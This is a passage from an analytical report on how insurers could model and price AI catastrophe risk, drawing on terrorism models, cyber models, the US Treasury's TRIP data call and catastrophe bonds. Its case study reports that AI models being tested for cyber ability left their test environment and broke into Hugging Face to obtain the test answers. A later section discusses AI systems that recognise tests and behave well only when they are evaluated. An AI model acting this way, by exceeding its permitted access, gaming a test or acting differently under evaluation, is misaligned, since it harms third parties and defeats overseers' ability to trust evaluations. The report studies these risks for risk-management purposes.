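| Damage has a physical footprint | Holds for bombs but not for malware or epidemics | Holds for a single machine but not for shared software | Mostly fails |
| An attacker hits a few targets at a time | Fails for cyberattacks | Fails if many firms share a model | Probably fails |
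| Goals can be inferred from statements and past acts | Mostly holds | There are no goals | Fails so far |
| The threat changes slowly enough to re-estimate each year | Fails for cyberattacks | Doubtful, because developers keep replacing models | Fails |

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models left the test environment and, without being told to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

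The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside investigators. An ordinary cyber policy could probably cover such a loss.

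Insurers don't agree on where such an event belongs. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, sorts AI losses into six families of events. Its report introducing them, *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), classes the intrusion as an "automated decision failure", along with an airline chatbot's promise of a refund that didn't exist. If a criminal had directed the same 17,600 actions, the intrusion would presumably have belonged with AI-assisted fraud and ransomware. The report adds that Anthropic has admitted similar incidents with its own models, so the intrusion wasn't a one-off, but a handful of cases is too few to establish a yearly rate.

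### Attackers are cheaper and need less skill

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. CyberCube's William Altman argues that the cost of paying a team used to limit how many such attacks were worth running and which victims were worth targeting. He expects small firms to become worthwhile targets as this cost approaches zero (quoted in Snape, 2026, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*).

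A criminal can expect to profit from an attack if the chance of success times the ransom exceeds the cost. If a team costs $50,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, only victims who would pay more than $500,000 are worth attacking. If an AI agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in a hundred, any victim who would pay more than $10,000 is worth attacking, and there are far more of those.

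An agent's running costs are already in that range. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), estimates that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text and code that developers bill for. At mid-2026 prices, this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws. The cheapest models would cost $50 to $100 but may fail more often. Prices are also falling. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, reports that Anthropic charges 60% less per token for the later Mythos 5, which would lower the cost to between $2,000 and $4,000. Criminals have other expenses, such as laundering the ransom, that AI may reduce much less.

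Technical skill has become a poorer guide to which attackers are dangerous. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised AI agents rather than by technical skill. Early in 2026, an attacker whom Laux and colleagues call unsophisticated used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries, mostly by finding weak passwords. In October, Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) described a campaign against more than 1,200 websites in which some break-ins cost about $50.

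So far these attacks haven't produced large insured losses. Altman calls the change "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

Biological attacks have changed less, because somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. But they also seem to require less expertise than before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI's growing ability at tasks such as designing pathogens makes biological misuse possible for people with less training. The warning doesn't estimate how many more people could now carry out an attack, which a terrorism modeller would want to know.

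When an AI system acts outside human control, the number of potential attackers depends on computing power. A terrorist group has to recruit and train each new member, whereas anyone with enough computers can run another copy of an AI agent. An agent that got access to those computers could perhaps run more copies itself.

### Who would stop the plot?

Woo's account of interception depends on conspirators giving one another away, so smaller plots are more likely to stay secret. Under this account, a plot of three people has a 40% chance of staying secret, compared with 5% for a plot of ten. Replacing accomplices with AI agents could therefore make a plot harder to intercept, since it leaves fewer people who might expose it and fewer relatives who might call the police.

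However, it does leave records with the company that runs it. Developers can read suspicious conversations and close accounts, as Anthropic did, so they now do some of the work that intelligence agencies do in terrorism models. A modeller could count banned accounts much as RMS counts convictions, but would still have to guess how many attackers the developers missed.

This protection disappears once people can run an equally capable open model on their own computers. According to Crosley, the British government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best openly released models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting access to a model also doesn't stop other developers from catching up. Aldasoro and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within weeks of the Mythos announcement, did slightly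 better than Mythos on the institute's expert-level tasks.

Terrorism models also assume that governments have time to tighten security after an attack. For software, the equivalent is fixing a flaw before many attackers can use it. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, according to figures the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published in June 2026 and cited in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. A few very old flaws can dominate an average, so the typical time may have fallen less. But many companies take weeks to install updates, so ten hours is too short for them.

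If an AI system acts outside its developer's control, the developer is in the best position to notice first. In July, Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally. However, Forlini, drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of July 18, about five days after the intrusion ended. An insurer could hardly infer from this case that developers will catch 90%, or any other share, of such events.

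### Losses without a location

The circles that insurers draw around likely terrorist targets work because a bomb damages nearby buildings. The 600 firewalls were spread across 55 countries, so no such circle could have enclosed them. An epidemic would also spread beyond any circle drawn around the place where the pathogen was first released.

Some AI losses stay in one place. In 2025, a Florida jury awarded $243m against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. The crash involved one road and a few people, but a faulty update to the same software could have affected cars everywhere.

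An insurer covering shared software would need to count customers by AI model instead of by street. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of business deployments of AI depend on three providers, so the largest must have more than a quarter of the market. If its models failed, at least one AI customer in four could have a claim on the same day, and the earlier arithmetic for losses with a common cause would apply.

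Insurers have difficulty even measuring their exposure. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan of a company's systems can show an insurer that the company uses Anthropic's Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. A firm that uses Claude to approve payments might have to close during an outage, while one that uses it to polish emails would lose little. Questionnaires help somewhat, but the answers soon go out of date. Laux and colleagues think insurers will need regular access to customers' internal systems, with their consent.

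The number of simultaneous targets is another problem for these models. Terrorists who attack more places run a greater risk of detection, but attacking more targets with software adds almost no such risk, as the campaign against 1,200 websites illustrates. An attacker could also reach thousands of firms through a single AI provider. In the game with two buildings, a provider whose failure would cost $10bn would need defences that stop 99% of attacks to be no more attractive a target than an undefended building worth $100m.

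No terrorism model includes the government as a cause of loss, but a government order can also stop a provider's service without an attack or a fault. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model three days after releasing it, and restored it on July 1 after negotiations with the federal government. Laux and colleagues describe this as the first time the US government directly forced a consumer AI model offline. Few businesses can have come to depend on the model in three days, but the same order against an established model would interrupt service to all of its customers at once.

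### What does the attacker want?

People who use AI to attack still have human motives. A gang that wants ransom will prefer victims with money, and a terrorist group that wants publicity will prefer famous places. In a ransomware campaign called JadePuffer, an AI agent handled everything from reconnaissance to extortion, but a person had chosen the target.

AI makes an attack's damage harder to predict even when the attacker's motive is clear. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, reports that in June 2026 an AI tool helping with an intrusion at an Australian energy company knocked a firewall offline. The intruder wanted access, and nobody had asked for an outage. Modellers could rely on the IRA's telephone warnings because the IRA controlled its bombs, but an attacker's restraint is a less reliable guide if the attacker's tools may go further than instructed.

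The Hugging Face intrusion is even harder to model. OpenAI had given its models the goal of doing well on a test, but a modeller who knew that would have had no reason to list Hugging Face as a target. It wasn't famous or symbolic, and damaging it would have achieved nothing. The models targeted it because they inferred that it might have the test answers.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, which may explain why the damage was so limited. Insurers would be unwise to assume the same restraint when pricing future cover, because OpenAI has deactivated the prototype and a different model with a different task might behave differently.

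### Why a malfunction has no equilibrium

The solution to Major's game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. A faulty update has no preferences and doesn't choose among targets, so there is no equilibrium to calculate.

Suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic system, and each has a 2% yearly chance of a $50m loss from its errors. Their combined expected loss is $2m a year. If doctors at one hospital halve its risk by checking the system's answers, the total falls to $1.5m, and the other hospital is no worse off. A terrorism model would move some of the risk to the unprotected hospital and raise its premium. That would be a mistake, because malfunctions, like storms, don't shift to less protected targets the way attackers do.

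Insurers can't use game theory to estimate how often malfunctions happen either. Even for terrorism, the equilibrium only distributes attacks among targets, and RMS has to estimate the number of attacks separately. For malfunctions, an insurer needs an engineering estimate, such as the rate of serious errors per use multiplied by the number of uses. Product liability insurers make this kind of calculation for medical devices and car parts. It works well when the product stays the same for years and its failures are independent. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and one defect can affect every user.

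AI systems acting outside human control fall between these cases. Like attackers, they can respond to defences, so guarding one place may well move the damage elsewhere. But a game theorist needs to know what each player is trying to achieve, and a developer may not know what intermediate goals its system will pursue.

### A year is too long

Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. An insurer that prices 2027 policies from 2026 claims is using data that is, on average, a year older than the losses it has to predict, even if claims arrive without delay. Losses needn't grow as fast as task length, but an insurer would have to know how the two are related before it could adjust its prices.

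AI models have improved especially fast at cyberattacks. According to an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos succeeded at 73% of them a year later. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

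A yearly review was more than enough for terrorism models, since RMS cut its estimate of planned attacks in 2012, about a decade after its first model. But cyber insurers have seen a threat change within a single policy year. In 2019, after the discovery of a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep and the spread of ransomware for hire, American cyber insurers' claims rose by an average of 30 percentage points as a share of premiums. According to CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), insurers fully recognised the change only when the year's accounts came out in early 2020.

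CyberCube's current model estimates a 10% chance that claims will exceed an insurer's plan by 20 points in a given year, and a chance in the low single digits that they will exceed it by 30. That is roughly consistent with the history of cyber insurance, in which a 30-point rise has happened about once. The same odds probably don't apply now, because the past two decades included almost no attacks by AI agents. If the risk rises partway through a policy, the insurer can raise its price at renewal but can't collect more premium for the months before that.

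### Tests that a system can recognise

If claims go out of date too quickly, insurers could test the AI systems directly. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, recommend that insurers use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if this worked. Testing makes sense for ordinary errors. For example, a company can run a customer service agent through thousands of invented complaints and count the wrong refunds.

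The method breaks down if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, an insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if the system recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 tests are informative, and they can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100 with the same confidence. If it recognises every test, the results contain no information about real use. The insurer can't tell these cases apart because the test record is the same in each.

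More tests won't solve this, because the insurer still wouldn't know what share of them the system recognises. A more capable system may also be better at recognising tests, so a new version could have a cleaner test record without being any safer. Terrorists hide their intentions too, but terrorism models rely mostly on real plots and attacks. The equivalent for AI would be incidents in ordinary use, but those data go out of date quickly.

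The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates a related problem, because the models were trying to get the test answers. If they had succeeded and nobody had noticed, OpenAI would have recorded a score for problems the models hadn't solved. Tests can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, so the models' behaviour in July overstates what a paying customer's system would do.

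Most available tests score a model's ability on fixed tasks, and Global Reinsurance reports that the broker Gallagher Re considers such scores unsuitable for underwriting. The broker wants tests with realistic and hostile inputs, repeated as developers update their models, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

Sometimes an insurer can't test the model at all. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Gallagher Re's June report, Pocock points out that the restricted release of Mythos kept one of the most capable models away from the people who were supposed to evaluate it. Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction, which was to let software companies fix flaws before criminals could find them. But it left insurers relying on the developer and a few official testers. An insurer covering OpenAI in July 2026 would have been worse off,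 because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the insurer may not have known existed.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Where data are missing, modellers can ask experts, as terrorism modellers do. The most detailed attempt for cyberattacks is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by the research group SaferAI. They built models of nine kinds of attack. In each, the expected yearly harm is

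number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past cases and intelligence on real attacks. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again (a Delphi study). To produce more estimates, they used language models that played the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew many random values from each estimator's ranges and combined them into a range for the total harm.

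In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. Increases in the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they did all contributed. Expected harm would rise considerably further if AI could reliably solve every problem in the study's two sets of test problems.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is a problem for insurers because the factors multiply. If plausible estimates of each of those three factors differ threefold, estimates of the total can differ 27-fold. The experts also disagreed more about AI that could solve harder problems, and these more capable systems are the ones insurers most need to price.

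The simulated experts usually predicted less harm than the human ones, and with less uncertainty. An insurer that relied on them would charge less and be more confident in its price, without any evidence that either was justified. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that other experts could identify where they disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* also predates Mythos, so its picture of current AI is out of date.

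*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the same steps for AI risks in general, not only hacking. Biological attacks would be harder to model this way because there are very few past cases from which to estimate the starting values.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a broader Delphi survey of 272 experts, produced more alarming figures. For 18 of the 24 risks it considered, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10%. A catastrophe meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100bn of financial loss.

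A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. For a $100bn loss, that gives an average annual loss of about $2bn, not far below the $2.8bn a year that American insurers have collected for terrorism cover. But the 18 risks are hard to combine. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 85%. The categories probably overlap, so adding up the risks would mean charging for the same disaster several times. The definition also mixes deaths with financial losses, and insurers would pay for only part of either. The survey is reasonable evidence that many experts are worried, but insurers can't use it to set a premium.

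### What insurers can reuse

The parts of a catastrophe model that calculate damage don't depend much on who or what caused it. A company loses the same sales in a twelve-hour outage whether a criminal, a faulty update or a runaway AI agent took the service down. An engineered disease spreads through contact between people, as a natural one does, though an attacker might release it in several cities at once. Insurers can therefore use their existing models of outages, epidemics and cyberattacks to estimate much of the damage from AI.

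CyberCube's framework describes a cyber catastrophe in terms of the attacker, the method, the shared technology and the loss. Laux and colleagues conclude that AI fits this framework well when it is a new attack method or a technology many firms depend on. It fits badly when AI itself is the actor, and when it does work that only people could do before, because the losses then spread into professional liability and other kinds of insurance.

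CyberCube's catastrophe model already had a "High" setting for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less inhibited, so the company also didn't need to rebuild the model when Mythos appeared. Insurers can switch this setting on to see how much more they might have to pay. Deciding whether such a period has begun, and how long it will last, still requires judgement.

Terrorism models remain useful when people misuse AI. In 2026, Russian-speaking criminals used the AI coding tool Cursor to help them break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms (Satter 2026, *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms*). People were still in charge, and police could look for them. Such attackers respond to defences and costs much as the models assume, even if there are more of them and they work faster.

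Defenders benefit from AI as well. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They still think the balance may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. Epoch AI summarises the argument of sceptics, who reply that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a few months is too short a period to judge the risk of losses that might happen once in fifty years.

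For misuse, an insurer could start from a terrorism or cybercrime model and allow a much wider range for the number of attacks. For a common malfunction, it could eventually estimate the frequency by counting failures. For a rare failure that hits everyone at once, or a system acting outside human control, it can make a usable estimate of the damage but has no good way to estimate the frequency, so some insurers work from written scenarios instead.

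## Estimating losses from written scenarios

Each year the US Treasury gives insurers a written description of an imaginary terrorist attack and asks what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes. The answers could show how much each insurer would owe after a given disaster but not how likely the disaster is, and the price of covering the largest losses depends heavily on that probability.

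### The Treasury's annual data call

Congress amended TRIA in 2015 to require the Treasury to collect data from insurers every year. Most of the questions in this "data call" concern premiums, policies and reinsurance, but since 2017 the Treasury has also described a hypothetical attack and asked insurers to estimate their losses.

The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) set a response deadline of May 15, 2026, with no extensions. American insurers skip the scenario if their capital and their premiums in the lines the program covers are both below $1bn. The scenario goes to larger American insurers, captives, and foreign insurers that sell cover in the United States without a state licence. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that nearly all the larger American insurers responded in 2026. It can't calculate a response rate for captives because most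 publish too little information.

Each scenario is specific enough for insurers to look up which of their policies it affects. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the 2024 scenario. In it, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, and releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims, assuming that every employee in the zone needed medical care.

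An insurer works out what its policies would pay after customers have borne their own deductibles. It then divides that sum between itself, its private reinsurers and the government, following TRIP's rules. The answers go to ISO, the organisation that wrote the standard AI exclusions, which combines them or removes the names before passing them to the Treasury. Adding up the Federal Insurance Office's figures for the three types of insurer gives these totals:

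| Data call | Place | Insured loss | Government pays at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3bn | $1.5bn |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1bn | $4.5bn |
| 2025 | Newark, New Jersey | $1.5bn | $0.3bn |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6bn | $4.8bn |

In all four cases the Treasury would recover its payments, plus 40%, through surcharges on later premiums.

The Atlanta total is much smaller than the $127bn of property damage that RMS calculated for a dirty bomb in New York, partly because the attacks differ and partly because RMS counted damage before applying any policy terms. The Federal Insurance Office notes that many property policies exclude radioactive contamination. A data call measures what insurers would owe, which may be a small part of the harm.

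### An attack on data centres and the cloud

The 2026 scenario is the closest to an AI failure. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the form for larger insurers, describes terrorists seizing a cargo jet after take-off and blowing it up over Ashburn, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion hits eleven data centres and an energy substation. The form gives the share of property destroyed at each distance from the explosion and assumes that 40% of the workers within 500 metres die.

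At the same time, the terrorists release malware that shuts down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, the next after three days and the rest after a week, so the average outage is about three days. Insurers had to estimate the profits that customers would lose during the outage, allowing for those with their own backups.

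Cyber policies account for nearly 90% of the $14.6bn. The explosion destroys buildings, but the outage reaches businesses all over the country.

The answers also show that losses would not fall in proportion to premiums. In the Ashburn scenario, larger American insurers would have only 29% of the losses, though they collect 78% of the premium in the lines TRIP covers. Captives, which collect 5% of the premium, would have 32% of the losses and receive almost half of the federal money, because their deductibles are small. The government would initially pay a third of the loss, whereas TRIP would pay nothing if a loss of this size were spread in proportion to premiums. Nobody could have worked this out from premium totals, and an AI pool would need the same information to set its retentions.

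The total may overstate the cost of any one attack, because the Treasury told each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost that insurer most. Suppose one insurer would lose $300m if provider X failed and $100m if provider Y failed, and a second would lose $100m if X failed and $300m if Y failed. Each would report $300m, for a total of $600m, but either failure alone would cost them $400m combined. An AI exercise could avoid this by telling every insurer to assume that the same model fails.

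The total also leaves out small insurers and legal liability. The Treasury has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because insurers find it hard to predict what claims would follow an attack by a third party. Liability made up about 12% of insured losses from the September 11 attacks, according to an estimate that the Federal Insurance Office cites. It could make up most of the insured losses from an AI catastrophe, so a scenario for AI would have to describe a court's decision as well as a technical failure, such as a ruling that the developer is liable for everything above $1bn.

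### The proposal for AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the federal government write scenarios of AI catastrophes and have insurers estimate the losses every year. They expect the scenarios alone to be useful, because working out how a disaster unfolds shows where someone could have stopped it. RAND has already run war games in which people lose control of an AI system. Such games don't normally end with a damage estimate, but insurers have the actuaries and software to produce one. Repeating the exercise would also give officials and insurers practice in working together.

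They cite a loss of more than $240bn from an attack on a nuclear power plant as an example of what TRIP can estimate. Treasury staff calculated that figure with commercial terrorism models rather than from insurers' answers, using the closed Indian Point plant north of New York City as the target. The staff warned that such results are not "rigid loss or casualty estimates". The largest total from insurers' answers in the past four years is the $14.6bn for Ashburn.

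Private insurers run scenario exercises too. Lloyd's, the London market in which many separate firms sell insurance, has studied disaster scenarios for decades, and its scenarios cover climate, terrorism and cyber risks. Carpenter and colleagues think TRIP's exercise is more reliable because it is larger. Lloyd's had 57 participating firms in 2023, whereas more than 700 insurers may have taken part in the 2017 TRIP data call. This comparison overstates the difference a little, since the 700 presumably include small insurers, which don't answer the scenario question. Carpenter and colleagues also write that the Treasury checks its catastrophe estimates against the states' figures, but the Federal Insurance Office describes a check of premiums rather than catastrophe estimates.

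The government's clearer advantage is that it can compel insurers to take part, which no private market can do to its competitors. This matters particularly for AI because an exercise confined to one market would miss most of the customers who rely on the same AI model.

### Unimagined, imagined and observed events

*Dark Speculation* provides the theory behind the proposal. It sorts possible catastrophes into three classes:

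- **Observed** events have already happened.
- **Imagined** events have not happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail to estimate the loss. The Atlanta bomb is one.
- **Unimagined** events are those that nobody has thought of. The paper labels them with the Latin for "God alone knows".

An event moves from unimagined to imagined when someone writes a scenario about it, and becomes observed if it happens. In the model, nobody forgets, so events never return to an earlier category.

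The basic model of losses is a compound Poisson process, which insurers also use for other rare events:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, summed from i = 1 to N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th one, and X(t) is the total loss by then. Catastrophes occur at a constant average rate of λ per year, however long it has been since the last one. Each loss is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean ξ. The average annual loss is then λ × ξ.

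Carpenter and colleagues estimate the total risk by calculating λ × ξ separately for the observed and the imagined events and adding the results. They call the sum the process-knowable risk estimate because it leaves out whatever nobody has imagined. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. That analyst's estimate is lower by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ and ξ are the values for the imagined events. For example, if imagined events would cost $550m a year on average and π is 0.2, the analyst leaves out $440m a year.

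This comparison measures the gap from the paper's own estimate, which could be wrong, so it doesn't prove that the analyst is further from the truth. The paper allows for random errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average out to zero, which they wouldn't if most underwriters made the same mistake.

### Why writers and underwriters should be separate

*Dark Speculation* describes a process in which an agency writes a scenario and a group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and cost. The agency combines these estimates with what people have learned from real events, publishes the result and starts again. In one sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.

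The paper recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. If one group did both jobs, its fears would affect the result twice, through the choice of scenario and through the probability. It might also avoid events it didn't know how to price. Commercial interests are another reason to separate the two jobs. Insurers that hope for a generous government guarantee would benefit from frightening scenarios, and developers would benefit from mild ones.

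TRIP's data call achieves this only in part. Insurers calculate the losses, but the Treasury writes the scenario, and its assumptions determine much of the estimated loss. In 2026 the form specified that a cloud provider would be down for a week, so an insurer that expected a month-long outage could not report the loss it expected. The insurers' estimates aren't fully independent of one another either. Many insurers use commercial terrorism models to produce them, and Moody's is developing a tool for the purpose. An error in a widely used model will appear in many estimates, and adding them together won't remove it.

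The largest difference from the process in *Dark Speculation* is that TRIP's form doesn't collect a probability. It produces an estimate of ξ for one scenario but not of λ.

### An invented example with three scenarios

Suppose an AI data call produces three scenarios, with losses of $10bn, $100bn and $500bn. All figures are invented. Some underwriters give them yearly chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000. Others agree about the two smaller events but put the chance of the largest at 1 in 200.

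| Loss | Yearly chance | Average annual loss | Average annual loss if the largest event is a 1 in 200 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1 in 100 | $100m | $100m |
| $100bn | 1 in 500 | $200m | $200m |
| $500bn | 1 in 2,000 | $250m | $2,500m |
| Total | | $550m | $2,800m |

Disagreement about one rare event changes the estimated average annual loss by a factor of five. A few decades without such an event would do little to settle the disagreement, as is the case with large terrorist attacks.

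Better estimates of the losses would help much less. If insurers found that the $10bn event would cost $15bn, the total would rise by only $50m. Loss estimates would still help in deciding how much capital a pool needs or where a government should cap its promise. A cap would also make the probability matter less. If the pool paid at most $100bn, as under TRIP, the average annual loss would be $350m with the lower probability and $800m with the higher one.

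The example also shows how the estimate in *Dark Speculation* could mislead. If the true average is $550m and underwriters arrive at $2.8bn, they overestimate it by $2.25bn. An analyst who ignored all three scenarios and estimated zero would be wrong by only $550m, although that estimate would still be a poor guide to how much capital to hold.

The Federal Insurance Office used a commercial cyber model, rather than asking insurers, to estimate the probabilities of cyberattacks. It applied the model to artificial portfolios based on 61 insurers' data. In one scenario, ransomware spreads by itself through a widely used operating system. The modelled loss averages $239m a year, with no loss in a 1-in-50 year, $3.3bn in a 1-in-100 year and $49.2bn in a 1-in-1,000 year. Years with losses of $49.2bn or more contribute at least $49m to the average, or at least a fifth of it. The Federal Insurance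 Office names the 2017 WannaCry attack as a similar event, but WannaCry cost insurers only about $60m. The modellers therefore can't use past claims to confirm how often a $49bn loss would occur, and have to rely on judgement, as they do for terrorism.

### Would it work for AI?

Carpenter and colleagues expect readers to doubt that a data call could handle AI. Their best reply is that insurers can reuse estimates from one scenario in others, since the damage depends little on whether AI helped cause it.

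However, if insurers' policies exclude AI, what they owe depends on the cause. A TRIP-style question about a terrible AI disaster could then produce a very small total. An AI data call would need to collect the loss with and without the exclusions, and an estimate of the uninsured damage. The estimate of uninsured damage would probably be the least reliable of these figures, because insurers know much less about damage they don't cover.

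Carpenter and colleagues also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. The data call can't have caused that recovery, because the Treasury first asked for a modelled loss in 2017, after cover had been widely available for years. The requirement that insurers offer cover and the federal guarantee are more plausible causes.

The argument about cost is stronger. Running TRIP costs the government $4m to $7m a year, and the Treasury estimates that a larger insurer needs about 90 hours to fill in the whole form. A trial for AI would be worth that money and time even if it only revealed which insurers depend on the same models.

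They also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, because it gives little weight to implausible disasters. *Dark Speculation* makes a similar argument about detailed stories, which are less probable than vague ones because every detail has to come true. Both arguments require someone to estimate the probability, but an exercise that copied TRIP exactly would publish a figure like $500bn without one, which seems more likely to alarm people than calm them. Underwriters would also have to decide how wide a range of similar attacks a detailed scenario represents, because the chance of a bomb at one particular corner in Atlanta is practically zero.

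One AI disaster might make others more likely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this but answer mainly that the exercise is worth trying anyway. The compound Poisson model leaves out such cascades because it assumes one catastrophe doesn't affect the chance of the next. In the three-scenario example, suppose the $10bn event has a 20% chance of setting off the $100bn event, and underwriters considered only the direct causes of each. The chance of a $100bn loss is then about 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 500, and the average annual loss is $750m instead of $550m. Scenario writers can include a cascade they have thought of by describing the whole chain as one event, much as the Treasury combined an explosion with a malware attack.

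**Unimagined events.** No exercise can price a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* claims only that regular practice would leave fewer disasters unimagined, and it warns that people who have written many scenarios may underestimate what they have missed. The Treasury has asked about one new scenario a year, ten in all, which is slow for this purpose. The RMS terrorism model contains more than 90,000 simulated attacks. A scenario can still be useful if it gets the cause wrong. Few writers would have imagined the Hugging Face intrusion, but the resulting loss was much like that from an ordinary data breach.

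### Could investors supply the probability?

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds, mainly to raise capital but also to find a market price for AI risk. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive a yearly payment from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the losses. Investors who misjudge the risk lose their own money, so they have a stronger reason to be careful than people answering a survey.

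The yearly payment to investors, as a share of the money they invest, is roughly e × (1 + m), where e is the expected loss as a share of the fund and m is a multiple that rewards them for taking the risk. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a payment of 10% to 14%. The 2% does not come from market data.

Once investors were trading such bonds, an insurer could try to infer the expected loss from the price. But a payment of 12% could mean an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of 5, or 4% with a multiple of 2. Both multiples are within the usual range for catastrophe bonds. AI bonds might need a higher one, because a disaster that triggered them would probably also reduce the value of the AI shares that many investors own.

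AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be informative, since it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale could also fail because investors didn't trust the definition of the disaster or had no model for assessing the risk.

The bonds' small size is a more basic problem. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10m a year each could support $350m to $500m of bonds at first. Any of the three events in the invented example would use up a $500m bond, so its price would depend on the chance that at least one of them happens. That chance is about 1.25% a year if the $500bn event is a 1 in 2,000 risk, and about 1.7% if it is a 1 in 200 risk. With a multiple of 5, the yearly payment would be about 7.5% or 10%, respectively. The average annual loss differs fivefold between the two cases, but an insurer could easily mistake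 the difference in payments for a change in what investors charge for risk. Learning the chance of a $500bn loss from the market would require bonds that pay out only after losses of that size.

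## Whether terrorism pools weaken the incentive to prevent losses

The price of insurance affects how carefully customers behave as well as who pays for a disaster. A company has more reason to spend money on safety if doing so lowers its premium. Insurance can remove much of a company's reason to prevent losses when the premium doesn't depend on safety, and a government guarantee that nobody pays for in advance can have the same effect for very large losses.

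### One company's choice

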